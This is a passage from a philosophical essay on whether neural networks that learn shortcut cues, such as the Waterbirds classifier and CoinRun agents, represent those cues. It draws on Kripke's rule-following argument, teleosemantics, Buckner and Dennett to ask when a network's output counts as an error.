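1. In training, A and B always or nearly always occurred together, and the network did well.
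2. When experimenters separated the cues, the network's behaviour followed B.
3. So B drives the network's behaviour in the test.
4. So B also drove its behaviour in training.
5. So the network had represented B all along.

Geirhos and colleagues reasoned this way when they inferred a "texture-based representation" from how networks classified the conflict images. The first two statements report observations, but each of the others needs a further assumption.

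### When the new input changes the processing

Using the test result to infer how the network handled its training inputs assumes that it processed both kinds of input in the same way. But separating two cues often produces an input unlike any in the training data, and this may weaken one of the signals.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that A adds 3 to a network's score in training and B adds 1. In the test images, A appears in an unfamiliar setting, and the early layers pass on only a fifth of its signal, so it adds 0.6. B now favors the opposite answer and subtracts 1. The network gives the answer B favors, although A supplied three quarters of its score in training.

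People also misapply words when conditions change. Guardo (2021) mentions in *Yet Another Victim of Kripkenstein's Monster* that we tend to call white objects red under certain lighting. We don't conclude from this that "red" meant *red, or white in that light* all along.

Disruption can leave a network's answers looking orderly, so orderly behaviour doesn't rule it out. A better check is to show A alone in the new setting, as the grey-background test did with birds. Disruption is not much of a concern in Waterbirds, because the training images were also composites and some of them paired a bird with the wrong background. It is more of a concern in CoinRun, because most of the agents that ran past the coin had been trained only on levels with the coin at the end.

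### Other cues and mixtures of cues

Even if nothing disrupts the processing, B may be the wrong description of what the network followed. An agent that passes a misplaced coin may be heading for the wall, going right or moving away from where it started. Another test can separate some of these explanations, but no finite set of tests can rule out every alternative, because there is always another rule that fits all the tested inputs and differs on an untested one. *Filter Equivariant Functions* (2025), a mathematical paper on extrapolation, states the sceptical conclusion that any function fitting the observed examples can be a valid way to continue them.

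Most such rules are too contrived to matter in practice, but training sometimes finds one that does. *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* (2026) reports on machines trained on binary addition with inputs of up to 10 symbols. On inputs of 41 to 500 symbols, the three runs scored between 72.2% and 83.2%. When the machines added 100-bit numbers, their sums differed more from the correct ones at the higher bits. With training inputs of up to 20 symbols, the scores were between 97.5% and 99.1%. The paper describes the rule learned from the shorter inputs as a "quus", a function that agrees with addition on the sums met in training and differs from it beyond them. But the machines might instead have learned addition and made more mistakes as the numbers got longer.

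Saying that a network "followed B" also usually summarises mixed behaviour. The two-input classifier with a = 2 follows the spurious cue when that cue is at full strength and the core cue when the spurious one is weak. Li and colleagues note that the field has no unified formal definition of a shortcut feature. Their measure is half the difference between the network's scores for two features.

A graded measure of this kind doesn't determine at what point a network represents one cue and not the other. Any threshold we set would make the content depend on our choice. It would be more accurate to say that the classifier's score represents the weighted sum x₁ + 2x₂, which is a definite content but is neither cue.

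### Kripke's argument about addition

Suppose we know that B alone drives the output, both in training and afterwards. It still doesn't follow that the network represents B, because how a system responds is a separate question from whether its responses are correct. The best-known argument for this distinction comes from Saul Kripke's 1982 book on Wittgenstein, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains the argument in detail.

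Kripke imagines that he has never dealt with numbers larger than 57. Asked for 68 + 57, he answers 125. A sceptic objects that in the past he used "plus" for a different function, quus:

x quus y = x + y if x and y are both below 57, and 5 otherwise.

If he wants to go on using the word as before, he should answer 5. His past sums fit both functions, just as the star images fitted both shape and location.

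The suggestion is absurd, but if it is false, some fact about Kripke must make it false. The sceptic allows him perfect knowledge of everything he has ever done and thought, so the argument doesn't depend on the limits of our evidence. If Kripke still can't find a fact that singles out addition, the sceptic concludes that there is none.

Kripke rejects several candidates for the fact that makes it true that he meant addition. He might say that he adds by putting two heaps together and counting them. The sceptic replies that by "count" he meant *quount*, which gives 5 for any large heap. A mental image or a special feeling doesn't determine the answer to a new sum either. A more promising candidate is a disposition, a standing tendency to respond in a certain way, so that he meant addition because he would have given the sum if asked. The claim that a network represents B because B sets off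 its response has the same form.

Kripke makes three objections to the view that our dispositions fix what we mean. First, our dispositions are finite, because some numbers are too long for any human brain to process. A person's dispositions therefore fit both addition and a function that differs from it only for those numbers. Second, we make systematic mistakes. Someone who always forgets to carry will answer 28 to 19 + 19. If her dispositions fix what she means by "plus", she means a function for which 28 is the right answer, so she has made no mistake. Third, what she means bears on what she should say, but a disposition concerns only what she will say.

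### Which dispositions count?

In reply to the first objection, the philosopher Simon Blackburn argued that a glass is disposed to break if struck on a distant star, even though it will never get there. Similarly, a person might be disposed to give the right sum for numbers she will never reach. Boghossian answered that the glass would be the same kind of object on the star, but a person who could add such numbers might need a brain the size of the universe.

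Jared Warren has a better reply, which breaks long sums into steps. I may die before I finish adding two enormous numbers, but I am disposed to do the step for each digit. Warren counts these linked dispositions together as a disposition to give the sum. Guardo finds this reply promising.

A classifier avoids most of the difficulty because it accepts only images of a fixed size with a limited range of pixel values. The number of possible images is therefore enormous but finite, and the weights determine a label for each one. In principle, we could list every disposition the star network has, but the list would not show which of its labels are mistakes.

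Warren answers the problem of mistakes by counting only some dispositions. On his account, a person means addition by "plus" if she gives the sum in the great majority of normal situations and tends to get the same answer when she rechecks. Situations are normal when nothing, such as drink or exhaustion, interferes with her thinking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that she might mean one of infinitely many other functions and be giving wrong answers in these situations. It questions whether Warren can exclude them all without assuming that she means addition.

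Guardo asks a more basic question in what he calls the Privilege Argument. A person has some dispositions that match addition and others, such as those she has when drunk, that do not. Why should the sober ones determine what she means? Even if Warren has found a set of dispositions that gives the expected meanings, he has not explained why that set fixes meaning. Neuroscientists support the claim that the neocortex stores general knowledge with evidence from brain lesions and imaging, and Guardo thinks a theory that reduces meaning to certain dispositions needs a comparable explanation.

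This question is especially hard to avoid when a network fails under shift. As with correlation, we can choose B only if we count the responses to shifted inputs, and we need a reason not to treat those responses as errors. Warren's condition on rechecking doesn't help, because a deterministic classifier gives the same answer to an image every time unless the classifier is changed.

David Lewis proposed choosing the more natural interpretation. He thought adding is going on in the same way, while quadding is "worse by a disjunction". Boghossian doubts that one notion of naturalness can cover both mathematical functions and properties in nature. Even if it can, the proposal helps mainly to rule out contrived candidates such as quus. *Coin*, *wall* and *right-hand side* are all fairly natural, so naturalness gives little reason to choose among them.

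Kripke's own answer, on Wittgenstein's behalf, is to stop looking for a fact inside the speaker. We say that people mean addition when their answers agree with the community's often enough, and others correct them when they go wrong. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) points out that a model under test isn't part of a continuing practice like this. Its answers are only compared with a benchmark, a fixed record of people's past judgments. The benchmark therefore shows whether the answers meet people's standard for the labels, but it doesn't give the network a standard of its own.

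Kripke thought that running a program does not exempt a computer from his argument, and Feser (2012) explains why in *kripke contra computationalism*. If a machine that has always given sums suddenly answers 5, it may be malfunctioning, or it may have been computing quus. The answer depends on which program it is running, but its physical behaviour fits both. *Not Even Computing Machines Can Follow Rules* adds that any physical machine realises its abstract program imperfectly. We could ask the engineers of a pocket calculator which function they meant it to compute, but the engineers who train a network choose only the data and the loss, not the rule it learns. So whether the machines trained on 10 symbols follow a quus or add badly is partly the same problem, though tracing how they handle each bit could show where their procedure departs from ordinary addition.

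In her 2024/25 doctoral thesis, *The Persistence of Indeterminacy*, Papic argues that the causal, teleosemantic and experience-based theories she examines all fail to explain content adequately. But she also argues that Kripke has refuted only particular proposals and hasn't shown that every possible theory must fail.

### Coin, wall or rightward: a calculation

Probabilities can show what we can learn about an agent from two tests, and what we can't. The numbers here are invented for illustration. Suppose we think an agent trained on CoinRun is equally likely to be heading for the coin, heading for the wall or going right. In one test the agent goes past a misplaced coin, and in another it goes through a permeable wall and keeps moving right. The middle columns give the probability of each result under each hypothesis.

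| Hypothesis | Prior | Passes the coin | Goes through the wall | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin | 1/3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5.3% |
| Wall | 1/3 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| Rightward | 1/3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 85.3% |

By Bayes' rule, the posterior probability of a hypothesis H is proportional to

P(H) × P(passes the coin | H) × P(goes through the wall | H).

The priors are equal and cancel out. The products of the two likelihoods are 0.05, 0.09 and 0.81, which add up to 0.95, so the posterior probability of "rightward" is 0.81/0.95.

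The final probabilities depend on which hypotheses we include. If we add "away from the starting point", which predicts both results as well as "rightward" does, and give all four hypotheses the same prior, these two each end up with a probability of 46%.

How much a failure shows also depends on whether the tests are independent. If we treated a second run through the wall as independent evidence, the probability of "rightward" would rise from 85.3% to 95.5%. But perhaps the 0.1 for the wall hypothesis is the chance that the agent fails to recognise a permeable wall as a wall. An agent with that problem would probably go through every time, so we would learn little from a hundred more runs.

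We can divide the "rightward" hypothesis into three. In all three, the right-hand direction drives the agent. They differ in whether the state behind its movements represents *right*, represents *coin* and is mistaken, or has no definite content. All three predict the same behaviour, so each has likelihoods of 0.9 and 0.9. If we split the original prior evenly among them, each ends up at 28.4%, and no further behavioural test can change their relative probabilities.

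The 85.3% therefore measures our confidence about what drives the agent. The calculation assumes that exactly one of the listed hypotheses is true. That is a reasonable simplification for causes of behaviour, except when several causes act together, but philosophers dispute whether there is a fact about what the agent represents.

### Better evidence about the cause

Separating the cues in several ways helps more than repeating one test. In CoinRun, experimenters could separately hide the coin, open the wall, and mirror the level so that the coin and wall are on the left. Each change might disrupt the agent in its own way, but it would be a coincidence if every disruption made the agent appear to have the same preference. The mirrored level would also distinguish moving right from moving away from the starting point if the character started on the right.

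Williams and colleagues recommend looking for patterns of breakdown typical of a particular algorithm. If the star network relies on location, its answer should change when any shape crosses from one quarter of the canvas to the next, which is a more specific prediction than a drop in accuracy.

Interventions on internal states can help determine whether the network registered A and went against it or never registered A, which behaviour alone leaves open. The edits to the maze agent's cheese channels are an example. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* describes a related intervention, which puts a network into the state that supposedly carries a given content. Researchers can then check whether the rest of the network responds as it should.

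Some interventions don't separate the candidates. In one method, iterative null-space projection, researchers train a linear probe to read a property from the network's activity, remove the direction the probe uses, and repeat until such probes fail. Williams and colleagues cite Harding's argument that this method can't distinguish the content researchers have in mind from a confounding one. For example, if bird and background always match in the images used to train the probe, the probe may pick up either cue, and removing its direction may remove both.

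An edit can put a network into a state that it would never enter by itself, so the worry about disruption applies here too. Even an edit that works perfectly shows what a state does inside the network, which doesn't answer Kripke's question about what makes a response correct.

### Retraining as a test of selection

Teleosemantic theories offer an answer to that question, based on why training kept a state. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière apply this idea to language models. They require that training favoured a state because the information it carried about something in the world helped the system.

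If training kept a state because it carried information about the background, the state should not gain the same influence in a run where the background does not predict the label. An experimenter can test this by training the network again from the same initial weights, with the examples in the same order, and changing only how often the cues agree.

Take the two-input classifier with a = 2, a learning rate of 1 and both weights starting at zero. The first update on the full data set gives the weights (0.5, 1). If we scramble the spurious cue so that it agrees with the label only half the time, its contributions to the update cancel and the weights become (0.5, 0). If we scramble the core cue instead, they become (0, 1). Each weight grows at this step only because its own cue predicts the label. So we could have found the selection for both cues by comparing the runs, without knowing the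 update rule.

Researchers have already run tests of this kind, mostly to correct a failure. In one, they trained networks on the repainted ImageNet pictures, and the networks switched to relying on shape. This is good evidence that ordinary training had favoured texture because texture predicted the label. In another, they trained agents on CoinRun with some of the coins out of place. Experimenters need many runs to establish such an effect, since maze agents trained in the same way with different seeds can end up with different preferences.

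Biologists cannot run this test on the frog's evolutionary history. They could breed frogs for many generations among inedible pellets, but the frogs they started with would already have the detector. To find out why it first spread, they would need the ancestral population and its pond, with one feature of the prey changed. That population and pond are gone, whereas anyone who has kept the code, data and seed can repeat a network's training run from the beginning.

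Retraining reveals only differences that affect the network's inputs or rewards. If the CoinRun program had given its 10 points for entering the last square instead of for touching the coin on it, every screen and reward in the original levels would have been the same, so an exact repeat of the training would have produced the same weights. On some theories of selection, it matters whether the points depended on the coin or the square. We would have to read the program or change the levels to find out.

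Researchers set up the conditions for these failures, so the failures aren't natural experiments on theories of content. In a natural experiment, events outside the researchers' control vary one factor and leave the others much the same. Sagawa and colleagues created both the correlation and the exceptions in Waterbirds. Langosco and colleagues chose where to put the cheese in training and where to move it afterwards.

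ImageNet and the original CoinRun fit the label "natural experiment" somewhat better, because nobody linked elephants with grey skin, or the coin with the right-hand wall, in order to study what networks represent. But experimenters separated those cues on purpose. A photograph of a cow on a beach is closer to a natural experiment because no researcher separated the cow from the grass, but it is weaker evidence because the light, the distance and the cow's posture may also have changed.

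## Error, narrower content or no fact: what the theories say

A network trained on Waterbirds classifies an image of a woodpecker pasted onto a lake as "waterbird". An agent trained on CoinRun runs past a coin in the middle of a level and continues to the end wall. Philosophers could agree about every weight in both networks and still disagree about whether either had made a mistake.

The two events differ in what training covered, and this affects the verdicts. The bird network was trained on images that included landbirds on water and learned to classify them correctly, while the agent's training never included a coin out of place.

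### Right about the water

On a theory like Neander's, a state's content stays close to whatever triggers the state. Bergman reports that Neander calls such contents "low", and calls contents closer to what makes the behaviour succeed "high". On this reading, neither the image classifier nor the CoinRun agent made a mistake. The low content for the woodpecker picture is *water*, and the picture did contain water. The CoinRun agent's goal is something like *further right*, which it reached.

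Neander's reason for not saying that a healthy frog makes an error also applies to the bird network. Nothing in the network had broken, and training had strengthened its response to water because water usually went with the right label. Attributing low content to the network also helps us predict what it will do next. If we show it the woodpecker in a forest, it will probably classify the bird correctly.

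The networks that Kirichenko and colleagues tested correctly classified roughly 94% of birds on plain grey backgrounds, with no water. If the output "waterbird" meant *water*, applying it to a gull on grey would be an error, even though the classification is correct. We could instead say that the output represents the mixture of bird and background that the network adds up, but the network computes the output from that mixture, so the output could never misrepresent it. Buckner's *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content* (2022) quotes Dretske's warning that we can always excuse a system of error by changing what it is supposed to indicate.

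A defender of low content can answer that the network's internal features have such content but its output does not. A feature that represents water would be right about the lake and wrong about a blue tarpaulin. The output could still mean *waterbird* and be false.

According to Bergman, Neander herself accepts that people often misrepresent things without malfunctioning, because we build up our ways of representing through learning and inference, and a good method of inference can still lead to a false conclusion. The frog is different because its reaction is presumably hard-wired. The bird network learned its reaction, so it is more like a person in this respect. It went from water to "waterbird", a step that was usually reliable. But a sceptic can reply that this step is an inference to a false conclusion only if the output already means *waterbird*, which is the point in dispute.

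The low reading fits CoinRun better, since nobody has given the agent's movements a conventional meaning. It also allows the agent to fail, because an agent whose goal is to get further right fails if an enemy kills it on the way. Its main weakness is that it leaves the coin out of the agent's goal, even though the agent only ever earned points by getting the coin.

### Wrong about the bird

On a theory like Millikan's, a state's content depends on the condition that made its past effects successful. The classifier's output therefore means *waterbird* and is false of the woodpecker. Likewise, the agent's goal was the coin, which it failed to get.

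The Waterbirds data support this reading better than a description of the shortcut suggests. A network that followed only the background would have misclassified 240 training pictures, and the loss on those pictures stayed high until the weights changed. When the bird and background conflicted, training favoured the answer that matched the bird. In CoinRun, the coin was always at the right-hand end during training, but the program still gave points for reaching the coin.

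If labels and rewards set the standard, though, so do mistaken labels, including those that class the western meadowlark as a waterbird. Calling a meadowlark a waterbird lowered the loss just as calling a gull one did. So the content might be *bird that the dataset's makers labelled a waterbird*, and a network that calls a meadowlark a landbird would be wrong. A follower of Millikan can reply that, as with the beaver's tail slap, the condition need not have held every time. Being a seabird or waterfowl explains nearly all the "waterbird" labels.

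The version of Waterbirds in which the background always matches the bird is a harder case. Suppose one laboratory labels these pictures by bird, writing 1 for a waterbird and 0 for a landbird, and another labels them by background, writing 1 for water and 0 for land. Their labels are identical. If they also use the same starting weights and the same order of examples, every update is the same, so they end up with identical networks. Yet on the high reading, when both networks answer 1 for a woodpecker on a lake, the first laboratory's network has made a mistake and the second's has not.

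Teleosemantic theories already allow duplicates to differ in content. Landau and Keren describe the best-known example, Donald Davidson's Swampman, who is created by accident when lightning strikes a swamp and is a molecule-for-molecule copy of a person. On classical teleosemantics, his states have no content because they have no history of selection. Shea agrees that they would have no settled content at first, but thinks they could acquire it once Swampman began to learn from feedback.

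The two laboratories present a different difficulty, because their networks received the same feedback and their histories differ only in why people gave it. On a high reading, including the labellers' reasons comes close to deriving content from people's intentions, but leaving them out means nothing distinguishes the two networks. The problem doesn't arise for the actual Waterbirds set, since labelling by background would change 240 of the labels. It does arise for CoinRun, because rewarding the last square instead of the coin would have produced the same agent.

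### Word contexts and things in the world

A state's consumer sometimes needs something less concrete than a bird. In *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, Mallory applies a consumer-based theory to an algorithm that produces word embeddings, lists of numbers that stand for words. An earlier lecture by Mallory concentrated on Word2Vec, which learns an embedding from the words that tend to occur nearby. Mallory argues that an embedding describes a fact about the contexts in which a word appears, so the embedding of "puffin" would be about those contexts rather than the seabird.

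If we extended that reasoning to Waterbirds, the output might represent only a fact about labelling, such as *pictures like this get a 1*. The two laboratories' networks would then have the same content, but it would no longer be about anything in the photograph. Mallory also argues that changes from one embedding to another correspond to changes in what they represent. A classifier with two answers has very little of this structure, so its answers can be interpreted in more ways.

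Mallory classes embeddings as "pushmi-pullyu" representations, Millikan's term for states that both describe a situation and direct a response. This may suit the CoinRun agent better than classifying its state as either a belief or a goal. A single state could describe the coin as on the right and direct the agent to go right. When the agent ran past the coin, it would have followed the direction, but the description would have been false. The marks in the maze agent's cheese channels may also both describe and direct.

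Coelho Mollo and Millière ask how a state can have intrinsic meaning, which doesn't depend on anyone's interpreting it. They distinguish five things that people have called "grounding" and argue that the relevant one is referential grounding, the connection between a state and what it refers to in the world. They think some language models have the right causal history for this, particularly those that developers have fine-tuned using people's judgements of their answers.

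They also argue that training on images is neither necessary nor sufficient for referential grounding. A bird classifier therefore wouldn't represent birds simply because its inputs are photographs. They don't claim that grounded models know or understand anything, so someone could say the Waterbirds network misrepresented the woodpecker without saying it had a false belief.

Cappelen and Dever also appeal to functions in *Making AI Intelligible* (2024). They ask how large a unit we can interpret with teleosemantic theories, without trying to choose among the theories. A cat's state might represent that there is a bird there, but it is less clear whether a part of the state represents *bird*. They mention that David Papineau works from the top down, starting with whole beliefs and desires. For the CoinRun agent, this would mean assigning a belief and a desire together, though we can predict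 the same run from different pairs.

### No fact until the cues separate

Perhaps training left no single answer. On Bergman's view, a state can have several contents at once, as when a frog tracks specks in order to track flies. Similarly, going right was the agent's way of reaching the coin, so both qualify, and running past the coin was a success by one standard and a failure by the other. The wall has a weaker claim to be part of the actor's goal, because reaching it brought no points and didn't help the agent get the coin. (Bergman leaves desires and other directive states aside, so applying his view to a goal goes further than he does.)

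Separating the cues can make the content determinate only if it happens during training. A test with fixed weights doesn't change the network, so if there was no fact about the agent's goal before it ran past the coin, there was none afterwards. New training could create one by rewarding the agent for reaching the coin somewhere other than the right-hand end.

By this standard, the bird network is a poor example of indeterminacy, since its training separated the cues 240 times, and the agent is a better one. But it's hard to say how much separation is enough. If one misplaced coin in 100,000 levels made the goal determinate, the content could change without any noticeable change in behaviour. Any higher threshold looks arbitrary. A defender of the standard could reply that determinacy comes in degrees and grows with the share of levels in which only the coin brings points. On this view, there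 would be no particular moment when the agent began to represent the coin.

Bergman argues that an indeterminate representation can still be useful. He imagines a talking frog hearing a sentence that could mean either "a fly is over there" or "a small, dark, moving thing is over there." The frog could still use the sentence to plan what to do.

The same is true of "waterbird", as long as the photographs resemble the training set. In that set, 1,297 pictures show a waterbird, a water background or both, and 1,057 of them (81%) show both. Someone who didn't know whether the label referred to the bird or the background would seldom be misled. But if waterbirds were as common as before and half the birds of each kind appeared on water, only 19% of the pictures with a waterbird or water would show both. The ambiguity would then do a great deal of harm, and these are the conditions that expose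 a shortcut.

### Where the system's own corrections would lead

On Buckner's theory, a state represents the property that it would probably come to indicate better if the system revised it through error correction.

His example is an animal that takes a plastic decoy for a duck. From past experience it expects quacking and feathers. When these don't appear, it has evidence of a mistake without being told that the object was a decoy, and it can give less weight to the features that decoys share with ducks. If such corrections would reliably make the animal's internal state a better sign of ducks, that state already meant *duck* when the decoy triggered it.

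Buckner uses the theory to interpret an experiment on ravens, which hide food differently when a rival can see them. Researchers had long disagreed about whether such animals represent *seeing* or only the direction of another animal's gaze. The ravens first learned to look through a peephole at food being hidden, so that they could steal it. Later they hid food themselves near an open peephole while recorded sounds suggested that another raven was behind it. They behaved as they did when a rival was in full view, even though there was no gaze to follow. Buckner concludes that they represented *seeing* and had found a new cue for it, though some sceptics remain unconvinced.

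Neither network could do this in normal use, because its weights stay fixed after training. The bird network will treat the ten-thousandth woodpecker on a lake just as it treated the first. Buckner says that frogs that can never learn to ignore pellets lack forward-looking content. By the same reasoning, neither network would have such content after training, so neither could be right or wrong in this sense. They might still have simpler contents, of the sort that Buckner attributes to natural selection and basic associative learning.

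Engineers could resume training, so the network might meet the condition "if it revised the state at all" were we to count the training algorithm as part of the system. But the content would then depend on which labels the engineers used. Bird labels would push the network towards birds, and background labels would push it towards water. Buckner excludes such cases by setting aside supervised learning, in which a programmer supplies the right answers. He thinks the programmer is then doing what a theory of content should explain. The bird network therefore doesn't qualify even during training.

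If we dropped this exclusion, the two-input classifier, trained on data with a few counterexamples and stopped early, would already represent the core cue, because more training would make it follow that cue. Its answers on conflict inputs, which still follow the spurious cue, would then be errors. Without counterexamples, more training makes the weights larger but doesn't change their direction.

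Buckner quotes a question from William James that describes this second situation: if all cold things were wet and all wet things cold, would we distinguish coldness from wetness? In the original CoinRun levels, an agent that kept learning would have just as little reason to distinguish the coin from the right-hand end. If coins were scattered around the levels, it would learn to seek them. So the forward-looking content of the agent's state depends on which environment we have in mind, and Buckner's definition explicitly mentions the environment.

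Of the parts of these networks, the CoinRun critic comes closest to fitting Buckner's account, because it learns from its own failed predictions of reward. If it kept learning in levels with scattered coins, it would probably stop predicting a reward at an end wall with no coin. Its original high estimate would then have been an error. It is unclear whether the account applies, however, since the critic predicts a single number rather than the next picture, and a programmer decided what earns points. But the brain model Buckner uses also starts with an unlearned response to things like food, and game points may be more like food than like labels.

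### What people use the network for

The people who make and use a machine usually set its standards of success. A stopped clock is wrong because people want clocks to tell the time. Clockmakers also know what each wheel is for, but nobody chose a purpose for the individual units of a trained network. Hurshman (2024) argues in *Do opaque algorithms have functions?* that the components of these networks have no functions derived from intentions, because engineers lack the necessary beliefs about how the components work.

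A 2026 conference abstract, *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, replies that they don't need such beliefs. It proposes that an AI system's "deployment function" is whatever people design, deploy or use it to do, and that a component's function is whatever it does to contribute to the system's function. For example, Roman concrete survives unusually well in seawater because minerals in it form plates that resist cracking. The Romans couldn't have known this, but they wanted the concrete to last, and the plates help it do so, so forming them is the minerals' function.

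On this account, anyone who uses the bird network to sort birds can say that its answer about the woodpecker was false. The two laboratories no longer pose a puzzle, because they made identical networks for different jobs. A network's function also doesn't depend on its training task, so a chatbot that a company deploys to answer factual questions has that function even if it was trained to predict the next token.

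The account is less definite about the feature that responds to water. On ordinary photographs, this feature helps to sort birds by carrying information about water, and thereby about waterbirds. Both descriptions fit the definition of a component's function, so the choice between low and high content arises again inside the network. If people use the network where backgrounds are unrelated to the birds, the feature contributes nothing and seems to have no function. Appealing to the conditions its designers had in mind, where the background did help, would bring back some of the network's history, which the abstract is meant to show we can do without.

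Langosco and colleagues trained the CoinRun agent to study how agents go wrong, so when it ran past the coin, it did what they hoped to observe. The natural answer is that this was still an error, because they designed the agent to collect coins as a means of studying its failures. Similarly, a pupil's wrong answer is still wrong when the teacher set the question to find out which mistakes pupils make.

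The best argument for deployment functions is that researchers usually talk about representation in order to predict failures and improve a network at its present task. The abstract concludes from this that present use should set the standard. The argument is persuasive for someone deciding whether to trust a bird classifier, but it doesn't answer Coelho Mollo and Millière's question of how a state could mean something independently of what people do with it.

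### A coin-slot machine in Panama

Daniel Dennett thought this question had no good answer. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he describes an American drinks machine that enters a certain state when someone inserts a US quarter. A metal slug of the right size and weight has the same effect, and we would say that the machine has mistaken it for a quarter. The machine is then moved to Panama, where its new owner uses it to sell drinks for quarter-balboa coins, which also trigger the state. Now a US quarter that triggers the state counts as the mistake. The machine hasn't changed, and Dennett holds that there is no deeper fact about which coin it really detects.

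Similarly, a picture archive might adopt the bird network to find photographs of lakes. The answer "waterbird" for the woodpecker picture would then be correct, and the same answer for a gull on plain grey would be a mistake. A game studio might use the CoinRun agent to check that players can reach the end of each level, in which case running past the coin would be good performance. Such changes have limits. Nobody could use the bird network to detect aeroplanes, because its answers carry little or no information about them.

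Dretske would have said that the drinks machine is a misleading comparison because it never learned anything. Engineers built it to respond to certain coins, whereas the networks acquired their responses through training that corrected their errors. Dennett replies by extending the story to frogs and people. He thinks the contents produced by natural selection and learning are no more definite than the machine's, because neither process favors one description of the world over another. Many philosophers take this as a reason to reject his view, because it seems obvious to them that they are thinking about quarters and not quarter-balboas.

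Dennett reaches the same verdicts on the two events as the deployment-function account. But an account based on intentions needs the birdwatcher who installs the network to have a definite intention about waterbirds. On Dennett's view, her intention is open to interpretation too, although there is far more evidence about it. She can look at the meadowlark's label and say it's wrong, which neither the network nor the drinks machine can do.

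### What experiments could change

The tests already described could settle some of the facts in dispute, such as which cues drive the bird network's answer and whether the agent registers a coin that it runs past. If the supposed water feature turned out to respond to any horizontal line across a picture, a defender of low content would have to stop saying that it represented water. Buckner's verdict would change if engineers let a network keep learning from its own failed predictions.

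A theory could base a state's content on the cue that drives it, the condition that made it successful or the job that people want done. The choice depends on what we want the theory to explain, and no experiment will settle it. To predict how the network will treat a new background, we need to know which cues drive it. To explain why training produced a network that sorts most birds correctly, we need to know what lowered the loss. A birdwatcher mainly wants to know when the label is false, which means judging it against the job that people want done.

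Bergman recommends keeping all these answers and no longer arguing about which one to call "the content". That would work if people differed only in their purposes. But Coelho Mollo and Millière think that some artificial systems have meaning of their own, and Dennett thinks that nothing does, so they would disagree even if they wanted a theory for the same purpose.

| Position | Woodpecker on a lake, labelled "waterbird" | Agent runs past the coin | What would change the verdict |
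|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower content | The water feature was accurate | No error: it was going right | Finding that another cue drives the state |
| Intended content | False: no waterbird was there | It failed to get the coin | Finding that labels or points depended on something else |
| Indeterminacy | Doubtful: training had separated the cues | A success by one standard and a failure by another | Training that separates the cues |
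| Forward-looking content (Buckner) | None while the weights are fixed | None while the weights are fixed | Learning from its own failed predictions |
| Deployment functions | False if people use it to sort birds | A failure if people designed it to collect coins | A new use or design purpose |
| Dennett | False for sorting birds, true for finding lakes | A failure or a success, depending on use | A new use |
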